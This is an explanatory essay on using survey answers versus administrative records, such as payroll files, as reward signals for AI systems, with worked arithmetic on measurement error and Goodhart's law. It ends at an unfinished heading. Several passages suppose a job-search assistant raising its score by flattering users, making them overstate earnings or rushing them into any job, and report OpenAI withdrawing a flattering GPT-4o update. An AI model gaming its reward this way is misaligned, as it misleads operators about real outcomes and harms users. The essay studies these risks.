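# Self-reports and administrative records as reward signals for AI systems

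## How a person's outcome becomes a reward for an AI system

Developers improve AI systems by scoring what the systems do and adjusting them to score higher. Usually the score measures the output itself, such as whether a program ran or whether a reader preferred one answer to another. A developer could instead score a system on what happened to its users afterward, such as whether they found work or recovered from an illness. Someone then has to find out what happened, either by asking the users or by checking records that employers, hospitals and schools already keep.

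People who evaluate social programs had to choose between surveys and administrative records long before chatbots existed. Barnow and Greenberg (2019), in *Special Issue Editors’ Essay*, introduced six papers on whether a program's estimated effect depends on the data source, and concluded that surveys and records can give considerably different estimates. Picking the worse source leads an evaluator to publish a wrong estimate, and training an AI system on that estimate builds the error into the system's behavior.

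### A job-search assistant, and some vocabulary

For example, an AI assistant might help people look for work by improving their CVs, suggesting vacancies and rehearsing interviews with them. Its operator wants more users to get jobs, and could base the assistant's reward on either users' answers to a follow-up survey or payroll records.

The example is hypothetical, but the UK government is working on projects close to it. Anthropic is helping it build an assistant for its website, GOV.UK, which will start with job seekers and remember their circumstances between visits. Anthropic's announcement mentions no reward tied to whether those people find work. The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) describes another project, due to start in January 2027, in which government engineers will build job-search tools for 16-to-24-year-olds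 and explore how to combine information held by separate public services. Human advisers will still make the decisions about support, but the same team could soon have both the assistant and the records.

An *outcome* is something that happens in a person's life after they use a system, here getting a job. A *self-report* is the person's own answer about that outcome in a survey, a rating or a follow-up question. An *administrative record* is data that an institution keeps to run its operations, such as payroll tax, insurance claims or school enrolment. It becomes a *linked record* once somebody matches it to the same person's data from another source, here their use of the assistant. Without the match, nobody can tell which people in the operator's logs also appear in the payroll file as earning money.

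A *reward signal* is the number that somebody trains, selects or pays a system to increase. An *optimizer* is any process that changes a system's behavior to raise that number, including a product manager's choice between two versions. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Survey answers and payroll entries are both proxies, although a payroll entry looks more solid. It is a line in a tax file, and the person may hate the job it records and leave within the month.

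### Feedback that isn't about outcomes

Most of the human feedback that developers already collect is not about outcomes. The best-known kind comes from paid raters and is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and shifts toward whatever scored well. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the score came from people, who compared pairs of short stretches of a system's behavior. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula,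 if one answer scores a point higher than another, there is a 73 percent chance that a rater prefers it. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this penalty in its definition of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still treats this pipeline as the standard one, alongside newer methods that train directly on the comparisons without a reward model.

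The contractors judged text, and someone comparing two cover letters can't know which one would have got the interview. The contractors also mostly hadn't written the prompts themselves. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mainly their labelers and researchers.

A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating the reply, often before acting on it. For example, someone can give interview advice five stars and later fail the interview because they followed it.

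Behavioral logs, which record clicks, conversation lengths and return visits, are even further away because they contain no opinion from the user. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used such logs as a reward on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters and virtual friends. In one version, they labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it, and trained a reward model on those labels. In live tests, conversations grew by up to 70 percent and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30 percent. This is a defensible target for an entertainment product. For the job-search assistant, it could reward failure, because a user who finds work has no reason to return.

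OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as evidence that the product is useful, but also that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". Both can be true of a general assistant, but then a return visit alone is weak evidence that the assistant helped. Measuring over a longer period doesn't solve this by itself. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that recommender systems built for "long-term value" mostly count long-term retention. *Position* (2026) proposes that language models have a well-being mode judged on delayed outcomes such as regret and progress toward goals.

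### Four strengths of optimization

How much harm a flawed measure does depends partly on how hard the optimizer pushes on it.

Training applies the strongest optimization pressure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them according to a weighted set of reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts. Every update can change how the model writes about anything, so training can produce behavior that no engineer proposed. Irvine and colleagues used a variant with weaker pressure. They left the chatbot's parameters unchanged, generated several candidate replies each time, and sent the one with the highest score, so they selected only among replies the chatbot might have written anyway.

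Adaptive allocation works on a fixed menu. Statisticians call the problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who must work out which of several slot machines pays best while still playing them. Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, ran one in Jordan with 3,770 Syrian refugees and local job seekers. Each person received a small cash grant, information on how to show their skills to employers, a psychological nudge to keep searching, or nothing. Six weeks later an interviewer phoned to ask whether they were in wage work, and the answers shifted the odds for the next arrivals in the same demographic group. If *p* is the computed probability that an option is the best one for a group, the chance of assigning it was

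0.05 + 0.8 × *p*

so that no option ever fell below 5 percent and the researchers kept learning about all four. By the end, 60 percent of new arrivals in one group of Syrian women were getting cash, which corresponds to a *p* of roughly 0.69.

Caria and colleagues' algorithm used refugees' self-reported employment, collected by phone at six weeks, as its reward signal. The call came too early, a problem that had little to do with the honesty of the answers. None of the options did much for employment at six weeks, so for most groups the algorithm had almost nothing to learn from and kept assigning about a quarter of people to each option. By four months, cash had raised the refugees' employment by 3.8 percentage points, a gain of 70 percent. In a simulation with employment at two months as the target, the same algorithm could have doubled the employment gains of an ordinary randomized trial.

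Companies also choose between finished versions by comparing a metric, usually in an A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of users. OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model this way in April 2025, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. A single choice between two versions has little effect on a model, but a long series of such choices starts to resemble slow training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that it had often tested separately.

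The last method is a contract that ties payment to the number. The UK's Restart Scheme, which began in 2021, paid companies to help unemployed people into jobs. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Restart Scheme statistics background and methodology* (2023), a company received a service fee plus a payment for each participant who, within 18 months, earned more than the equivalent of 26 weeks of work at 16 hours a week on the National Living Wage. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, has a comparable scheme for technology-supported care called ACCESS. *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, mentions a target of lowering blood pressure by 10 mmHg and, for depression, a validated questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. According to Mondaq, a site that carries legal briefings, at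 least half of a provider's patients must meet all their targets for the provider to receive full payment in 2026–2027.

A payment acts on a company rather than changing a model's parameters directly. The company can respond with training, bandits and A/B tests, or by doing things no algorithm can do, such as changing which clients it recruits.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart warned, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that optimizing a proxy tends to improve the true objective until the two diverge, after which more optimization makes the true objective worse. This happened with high probability across a wide range of environments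 and pairs of true and proxy rewards.

Early training on survey answers would probably teach the assistant useful things, since people with jobs generally report having jobs. Once the easy improvements run out, higher scores may come from pushing users into any job at all before the survey week, or from making them want to give a kind answer. The operator's chart looks the same in both phases because it plots survey answers, which are only a proxy for the intended outcome.

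### From event to reward

The two signals pass through different hands on the way to the operator.

| Step | Survey answer | Who can alter it | US payroll record | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | User starts a job | User, employer, assistant | Employer pays the user | User, employer, assistant |
| Capture | Operator decides whom to ask, when and in what words | Operator | Employer reports the wages after the quarter ends | Employer |
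| Delivery | User answers, or ignores the question | User, assistant | State office receives the report and passes it on | State office |
| Matching | Operator attaches the answer to the user's conversations | Operator | Someone links the record to the assistant's logs | Whoever does the linking; the user, by refusing consent |
| Scoring | Operator turns answers into a number and decides how to treat silence | Operator | Operator turns earnings into a number | Operator, or whoever writes the contract |

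The most important difference here is that the assistant takes part in delivering the survey, after weeks of talking to the person who will answer it. It may have made that person more employable or only more grateful, and a survey score alone isn't enough to tell which.

An AI assistant does not talk to the employer's payroll department, and the employer has little reason to care how the assistant scores. US employers file wage reports because federal law requires them to, and states use the reports to assess unemployment taxes and check benefit claims, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Records Program Technical Notes*. This protects the reward from manipulation, but it works best for the fields that somebody checks. For *The case for enhanced wage records*, Evermore and Raderman (2026) interviewed officials in states that also collect occupations and work locations, and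 heard of businesses that list every employee under one occupational code, which in a hospital would put cleaners and doctors in the same occupation. An operator who rewarded the assistant for placing people in their own trade could therefore be rewarding it based on wrong codes. Work that an employer never reports is a separate problem, because neither tax data nor state wage records capture informal jobs, according to the Department of Labor's *Data on Earnings Report*.

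The insulation delays the reward. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gets preliminary wage data about six months after a quarter ends and final data after about nine. British employers report faster, on or before each payday, and the Department for Work and Pensions relied solely on those reports to identify employed outcomes in another of its job schemes. Yet the final count for a group of Restart participants took 21 months: 12 months on the scheme, 6 more in which earnings counted, and 3 for late reports.

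Official data can also come from an interested party, so anyone planning to use a record as a reward should find out who entered it. Restart used tax authority data on employees' earnings, but for self-employed participants the company itself reported the outcome to the department and then collected the payment. ACCESS providers also submit their own patients' readings and questionnaires.

### The work, in order

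An operator who wants to reward the assistant based on people's job outcomes has six tasks, and a mistake in an early one is hard to fix later.

1. Choose the outcome. "In work" could mean any paid hour, a job that lasts six months or a job the person wanted, and neither source covers all three.
2. Estimate the error in each source, especially error that the assistant's own behavior might change.
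3. Test for gaming before launch, by looking for ways to raise the score without getting anyone a job.
4. Bridge the delay, since a developer who updates a model every few weeks can't wait 21 months for each result.
5. Settle access to data: who may link a user's conversations to their earnings, and with what consent.
6. Combine the sources and keep monitoring, because a measure that tracked employment at launch may stop doing so once the assistant has adapted to it.

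## Choosing the outcome: what surveys and records can and cannot see

Which source an operator can use depends largely on the outcome they choose. Payroll records show most cases in which a user of the job-search assistant earned wages from an employer, but only the user knows whether they wanted the job.

It helps to state the outcome in one sentence and then work out who would have to notice it for any data to exist. A survey can capture the outcome only if someone noticed it, remembers it and is willing to talk about it. An administrative record exists only if an institution had its own reason to record the outcome.

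### Jobs that wage files miss

US evaluators mostly measure employment with the states' quarterly wage files. These files omit informal work, self-employment, independent contracting, federal jobs and any work outside the state. *Do Estimated Impacts on Earnings Depend on the Source of the Data* (Barnow and Greenberg, 2015) also lists railroads, small farms and some nonprofits as missing. Most states' files lack hours and hourly pay too, so an operator can't tell whether someone earned more because their hourly pay rose or because they worked longer.

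Van Dok and Schaberg (2023), in *Do Employment-Related Outcomes Differ Depending on Which Data Source Is Used?*, cite two estimates of the share of jobs missing from state employment records, 10 percent and 13 percent. The share can be much higher among poor people. They had five sources of employment data on about 4,000 single parents on welfare who entered a study of a job program in Portland, Oregon, in the 1990s. In the quarter of their survey interview, 61 percent of the program group said they were working, while Oregon's records showed 48 percent working. By those figures, the state records missed about a fifth of the employment people reported.

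Across the whole sample, about 16 percent of people had a job only according to the survey, and 7 percent only according to the records. Some of the 7 percent may not be errors, because the survey covered work on the day of the interview, while the records include anyone with wages at any point in the quarter.

Portland is also on the border with Washington state, and Oregon's records cover only jobs in Oregon. Five years after people entered the study, employment in those records was 4.8 percentage points higher in the program group than in the control group. In national records, the difference was 2.8 points and not statistically significant. Van Dok and Schaberg suggest that the program steered people into Oregon jobs while more of the control group found work across the border. The 4.8-point estimate narrowly passed a lenient test of significance, so part of the gap may be due to chance.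 Still, an operator using the state records would have credited the program for where people worked as well as whether they worked.

When evaluators find no wages for someone, they usually enter zero. Barnow and Greenberg point out that many of these people really are out of work, but others are freelancing, have moved away or have a wrong Social Security number on file. Suppose 50 of every 100 users would find payroll jobs if the assistant recommended only payroll jobs, and 60 would find work, half of them as freelancers, if it also recommended freelancing. The wage file would show 50 successes for the first kind of advice and 30 for the second, so training on the file would teach the assistant to give the worse advice.

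An operator can reduce the error by using a national file, adding tax returns for the self-employed, and recording "no match found" separately from "matched, no earnings". If the remaining error is larger for people who used the assistant than for people who didn't, it is differential error, which is harder to correct.

### Spending and arrests

A wage report is a fairly direct measure of employment, because being paid is a large part of having a job. Many other records show what an institution did about a person, and the institution's practices can change while the person's condition stays the same.

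The best-known example comes from US health care. Health systems run programs that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems buy software that scores patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used product that predicted each patient's future health care costs. They used diagnoses and test results to compare the health of patients with the same score, among about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one academic hospital.

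Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. The software had correctly learned that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick White patients, because they had less access to care. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the people selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

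The software predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so an audit of its accuracy would have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity test would also have approved cost, because it reliably measures how much care people use. The mistake was using cost to stand for need, an error statisticians call label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats this software as a well-known example.

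Beyond the one hospital studied, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The researchers and the manufacturer then built a version that predicted chronic conditions as well as cost. This reduced the bias by 84 percent according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, or 86 percent according to Chicago Booth. The new target is better, but it still comes from records, so it misses chronic conditions in patients who never see a doctor.

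Arrests are a similar proxy for offending. An offense leads to an arrest only if somebody reports or spots it and an officer then decides to arrest a particular person. *The War on Marijuana in Black and White* (American Civil Liberties Union, 2013) found that police arrested Black Americans for marijuana possession at 3.7 times the rate of White Americans, although the two groups reported using it at similar rates. An operator who rewarded a rehabilitation app for fewer arrests would be measuring policing as well as users' conduct. Comparing arrests with self-reports exposed the fault in the arrest records, even though people have an obvious reason to lie about drug use.

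### Errors in survey answers

Surveys can cover freelance work, loneliness and pain, but people make mistakes in answering them, and some of those mistakes are predictable.

Memory is one cause. Barnow and Greenberg describe research in which people reported higher earnings when interviewers asked about each job separately than when they asked for one total. The job-by-job answers were also further from employers' records, which could mean that people exaggerated, or that the records were missing the same small jobs that people forget when giving a total. Memory also affects reports of pain. *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996) found that patients' later ratings of a colonoscopy depended mostly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it took. Asking patients during the procedure therefore measures something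 different from asking them a month later.

People also give answers that make them look good. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked university graduates about embarrassing matters such as failed courses and checked the answers against the university's records. Graduates admitted more, and answered more accurately, on a web form than to a human interviewer. People may respond to an assistant that has coached them for weeks more as they would to an interviewer than to a web form, which is a reason to send the follow-up question from a different source.

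Two people in the same situation can also choose different points on a scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) found that people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. The researchers also asked respondents to rate fictional people with specified amounts of influence. When they used those ratings to put the answers on a common scale, Mexico came out higher. Randomly assigning users to versions of an assistant evens out differences in how people use a scale, unless the assistant itself changes how they use it. For example, an assistant that teaches people to talk about their feelings might raise reported sadness without making anyone sadder.

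Adaptation is harder to classify as an error. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger found that more than half of the people they interviewed with serious, lasting disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Those people may have built good lives and answered correctly, or they may have lowered their standard for "good". An operator who rewards satisfaction needs to decide whether to treat adaptation as an error, because an assistant could raise job satisfaction by getting people used to bad jobs.

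Finally, some people don't answer surveys, and they differ from those who do. Barnow and Greenberg cite a telephone survey of people leaving a US training program, in which 70 percent of those who left with a job responded, compared with 50 percent of those who left without one. If half of all leavers had jobs, the employment rate among respondents would be about 58 percent.

### Effects that people can't observe

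A user can report that she has a job, but to report that she got it because of the assistant, she would have to know what would have happened without the assistant.

A study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own productivity. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on open-source software they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24 percent and estimated after the study that it had shortened it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

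Self-reports can still be useful. The 19 percent slowdown was itself calculated from the times developers logged after each task. When Becker and colleagues checked a subset of these logs against screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25 percent and the logs showed 24 percent. The developers could report how long a task had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken otherwise. Randomization supplied that comparison without relying on their estimates.

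A survey should ask about events ("are you in paid work this week?"), and evaluators should estimate the effect by comparing groups. A question such as "did the assistant help you?" leaves users to estimate the effect themselves. The developers may also have been reporting how easy the work felt rather than what they were asked about. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69 percent kept using the study's AI code editor afterward. If ease is worth rewarding, the survey should ask about it.

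Students can similarly misjudge how much they have learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) assigned Harvard physics students either to polished lectures or to classes where they worked on problems together. The students in the problem-solving classes scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) described it as an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The ten developers who returned from the first study worked 18 percent faster with AI, and 47 new ones worked 4 percent faster, though both margins of error included no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because keen AI users refused to join a study that would take their tools away half of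 the time, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The same selection bias affects a survey that unemployed people ignore.

In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR knew of no other study that had compared people's estimates with an experiment on the same people and measure.

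Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from a record instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, a standard economic model gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times as much research output. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and others at METR disagree. The weak point is what a line of code is worth. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people now build tools that they would never have bothered to write by hand. A rough correction for longer code alone brings the estimate down to about 2. Merged code, like health spending, is a record of activity.

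METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports the newest result, from a pilot that gave everyone the same task. People working with the model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

### The Oregon lottery

So far, either surveys or records have usually been the better source for a given question. But in Oregon, two good measurements of the same people gave different answers.

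In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, because it had too few for the roughly 90,000 people who wanted them. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) surveyed people by mail after about a year and estimated that coverage raised the share who called their health good or better by 13 percentage points, from 55 percent. *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) interviewed more than 12,000 people around Portland about two years after the lottery, measured their blood pressure and took blood samples. Many winners never enrolled, so the researchers scaled up the difference between winners and losers to estimate the effect of having Medicaid.

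| Measure | Share in the control group | Estimated change with Medicaid, in percentage points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive screen for depression (questionnaire) | 30.0% | −9.2 | −16.7 to −1.6 |
| High blood pressure | 16.3% | −1.3 | −7.2 to 4.5 |
| High cholesterol | 14.1% | −2.4 | −7.8 to 2.9 |
| Blood sugar in the diabetic range | 5.1% | −0.9 | −2.4 to 0.6 |

People may have felt better about their health without becoming healthier. The timing of the improvement in self-rated health supports this interpretation. Finkelstein and colleagues found about two-thirds of that improvement in a survey taken roughly a month after coverage began, before people had used noticeably more care. Relief at being insured can affect people's answers that soon, but most benefits of treatment take longer to appear.

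Another possible explanation is that physical health improved, but too little for the study to detect. Few participants had any one of these conditions, and the confidence intervals are wide enough to include useful benefits, so the results don't show that there was no improvement. Baicker and colleagues calculated that the extra diabetes medication people were taking should have lowered average blood sugar by an amount well within the study's margin of error.

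The third reading is that the questionnaires and the blood tests measured different things, and both were accurate. Insurance protects people's finances as well as their health, and in Oregon it nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills. Someone who no longer fears those bills may well be less depressed even if their cholesterol hasn't changed. There is also no blood test for depression, so clinicians diagnose it largely by asking patients about their symptoms.

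These readings are compatible. The third is the most convincing for depression, and the first probably explains much of the early jump in self-rated health. The practical risk is treating the blood tests as the "objective" version of the questionnaire. An operator who did that would have scrapped something that reduced depression by nearly a third. Relying on self-rated health alone has a different risk, because an operator might have claimed physical benefits that nobody had detected.

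The blood tests were the researchers' own measurements, and administrative records would have given yet another result. Medicaid increased diagnoses of diabetes, presumably because more people saw a doctor, so an operator counting diagnoses would have concluded that insurance made people ill. But records were the better source for emergency visits. *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use* (Taubman, Allen and colleagues, 2014) used hospital records and found a 40 percent increase in visits, while the earlier mail survey had found no significant change.

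In the table below, "valid" means an operator could use the source as the main measure after ordinary checks, and "partial" means it needs a second source.

| Outcome | Survey | Administrative record |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Partial: covers freelance and informal work, but people misremember amounts | Valid for payroll wages in the area the file covers; partial for total earnings |
| Loneliness | Valid: the feeling is the outcome, though some people won't admit to it | Useless: no institution routinely records it |
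| Learning | Useless if it asks students how much they learned | Valid for scores on an independently marked test; partial for teachers' grades |
| Pain | Valid at the time; partial from memory | Useless alone: a painkiller prescription records a doctor's decision |
| Mortality | Useless: a death looks like any other unanswered survey | Valid where death registration is nearly complete; partial for cause of death |

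## Calculating what measurement error does to an optimizer

A measure can be accurate enough to publish and still be a poor thing to optimize. An estimate of one program's effect includes whatever error the data happen to contain, but picking the best of many versions, or training toward a higher score, tends to select for large errors that raise the score. The harm depends on the kind of error, and we can calculate it with fairly simple arithmetic.

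### Random noise

Suppose an operator has 100 versions of the job-search assistant (all numbers here are invented). The versions' true effects on users' monthly earnings have a standard deviation of $100. The operator estimates each version's effect from a survey, and chance, such as which users were sampled, adds noise that also has a standard deviation of $100.

Variances of independent quantities add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(100² + 100²) ≈ $141. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version therefore looks about 2.51 × 141 ≈ $354 better than average, but is actually about $177 better.

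It loses half because each estimate is a true effect plus noise, and here the two have the same spread. Neither is more likely than the other to explain a high total, so on average each supplies half of it. In general, the best guess of a version's true effect, measured from the average version, is its estimate multiplied by a shrinkage factor:

variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of noise)

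This factor is the slope from regressing the true effect on the estimate, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the estimate. The noise is unrelated to the true effect, so the covariance equals the variance of the true effects. In the example, the factor is 10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this disappointment occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are all worth zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, yet the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average. According to a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), their remedy was hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole set of candidates to determine how far to shrink each estimate.

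Shrinking every estimate by the same factor lowers the operator's expectations but doesn't change which version wins. The winner can change when some versions have fewer survey answers than others, because their estimates are noisier and shrink more. For example, an estimate of $300 with a noise standard deviation of $200 shrinks to $60, while an estimate of $150 with a noise standard deviation of $50 shrinks only to $120.

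Noise like this wastes effort, but it doesn't make searching through more versions harmful. With 10,000 versions instead of 100, the winner would look about $544 better than average but really be about $272 better. Both the real gain and the amount by which the measurement overstates it are larger than with 100 versions.

### Errors that pull toward the middle

In *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*, Bound, Brown and colleagues compared the survey answers of workers at a large firm with the firm's records, and a second set of survey answers with Social Security records. People reported their earnings fairly accurately in both, but low earners tended to overstate theirs and high earners to understate theirs. This negative relationship between the error and true earnings is called mean-reverting error.

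Suppose the survey shows only 70 percent of any real difference, so that a version that raises earnings by $100 appears to raise them by $70. This alone wouldn't change how the versions rank, but the random noise doesn't shrink with the differences, so it causes more ranking errors. With noise of $100 as before, the version that scores highest out of 100 looks $306 better than average but is really $144 better, compared with $177 when the survey shows differences in full.

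If the noise were only $30, the winner would look $191 better and really be about $230 better, so the operator would be pleasantly surprised. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a shrinkage factor that covers both cases:

(*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* is the variance of the true effects, *b* is the variance of the errors and *c* is the covariance between them, which is negative for mean-reverting error. With noise of $30, the factor is 7,000 ÷ 5,800, or about 1.2. Majka and El-Mhamdi also proved that, when the true effects and errors are normally distributed and the true effects vary more, increasing the measure keeps raising the true goal. They call this case "benign" because the optimizer does no harm, although the measure becomes less useful for distinguishing the very best candidates.

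### A few enormous errors

The reassuring results depend on errors following a normal distribution, in which huge errors almost never happen, but surveys do contain them. If one of 200 respondents types annual pay of $36,000 into a box meant for monthly pay of $3,000, the group's average rises by $165. An error of that size could easily make that group's version of the assistant rank first among 100 versions.

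El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what such errors do to selection. When the errors follow a power law, with extreme values more common than among the true effects, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Selecting more strictly then makes the result worse. They suggest a rough limit: if the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of ρ, it can backfire to keep a smaller top share than

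√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.99, an operator could safely select the top 14 percent, but no smaller a share. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the noise were normally distributed, the operator could select far more strictly at either correlation, so the correlation alone is a poor guide to how hard it is safe to optimize. An operator can cap the largest errors by discarding impossible answers or by rewarding a yes-or-no outcome, such as having a job.

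### Errors that differ between groups

In all these cases, the assistant does not influence how people report. Differential error does not average out and can be much larger than the effect.

Barnow and Greenberg built a simple model of it in their 2015 paper. Let *Y* be a group's true average earnings. People overstate their earnings in surveys by a factor *O*, usually above 1, while records understate them by a factor *U*, usually below 1. With the subscript 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, the two estimates of a program's effect are

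survey: *O*₁*Y*₁ − *O*₀*Y*₀

records: *U*₁*Y*₁ − *U*₀*Y*₀

and the difference between them is

(*O*₁ − *U*₁)*Y*₁ − (*O*₀ − *U*₀)*Y*₀

In their illustration, true annual earnings are $11,000 in the treatment group and $10,000 in the control group, so the program's true effect is $1,000 a year. If *O* − *U* is 0.4 in both groups, the two estimates differ by $400. If it is 0.425 in the treatment group and 0.375 in the control group, they differ by $925. The separate values of *O* and *U* in the table are invented, but they match these values of *O* − *U*.

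| Reporting | *O*₁ | *O*₀ | *U*₁ and *U*₀ | Survey estimate | Record estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Same errors in both groups | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | $1,200 | $800 | $400 |
| Treatment group overstates more | 1.225 | 1.175 | 0.8 | $1,725 | $800 | $925 |

When both groups misreport in the same way, both sources still show a 10 percent gain, because the errors scale each group's earnings equally. An operator could use either source to compare versions of the assistant and would usually pick the better version.

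A small difference in overstatement between the groups distorts the estimate so much because the error is proportional to people's total earnings, while the operator is trying to measure a small change in them. Each extra percentage point of overstatement in the treatment group adds $110 to the survey estimate, which is 11 percent of the true effect.

Measurement error can reverse a choice between two versions of an assistant. Suppose users of the old assistant earn $10,000 and overstate it by 15 percent. Version A raises earnings by $300 and leaves the rate of overstatement unchanged. Version B doesn't change earnings, but its encouraging tone leads users to overstate by 20 percent. The survey shows a gain of $345 for A and $500 for B, so the operator launches B.

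Imbalances like this have many ordinary causes. Interview coaching teaches people to describe their work in the best light, and the habit may carry over to a survey. The bias can also go the other way. Barnow and Greenberg discuss experiments with payments that fell as earnings rose, which gave only the treatment group a reason to underreport earnings.

Comparing surveys with records can reveal an imbalance, but it gives only the ratio *O* ÷ *U* for each group. A higher ratio among the assistant's users could mean that they exaggerate more, or that they answer honestly but the assistant helped them into freelance work, which payroll records miss. Barnow and Greenberg's proposed correction assumes that the records are equally incomplete for both groups, which would be wrong for an assistant that recommends freelancing.

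### People who don't answer

Barnow and Greenberg add survey nonresponse with two more quantities. *R* is the share of a group that responds, and *f* is nonrespondents' average earnings divided by respondents'. If people who don't answer earn less, *f* is below 1 and the survey average is too high. Without any misreporting, the survey shows a group average of

*Y* ÷ (*R* + *f*(1 − *R*))

Suppose 70 percent respond in each group and nonrespondents earn 90 percent as much as respondents. The true effect of $1,000 then looks like $1,031, which hardly matters. But if nonrespondents earn 60 percent as much as respondents in the treatment group and 80 percent as much in the control group, the survey averages are $12,500 and $10,638, and the effect looks like $1,862. An operator who checked only the response rates would miss this error, because they are still identical.

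A program that works could plausibly produce that pattern. If the people it helped are keen to answer and the people it didn't help have stopped opening its messages, the gap between respondents and nonrespondents widens in the treatment group.

Misreporting and nonresponse multiply each other, because only respondents can exaggerate. The full survey estimate is

*O*₁*Y*₁ ÷ (*R*₁ + *f*₁(1 − *R*₁)) − *O*₀*Y*₀ ÷ (*R*₀ + *f*₀(1 − *R*₀))

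Together, the unequal overstatement from the table and these unequal nonrespondents make a true effect of $1,000 appear to be about $2,810. Administrative records don't have this kind of nonresponse. Instead, evaluators enter zeros for missing people, which lowers *U*.

### Errors that the optimizer can produce

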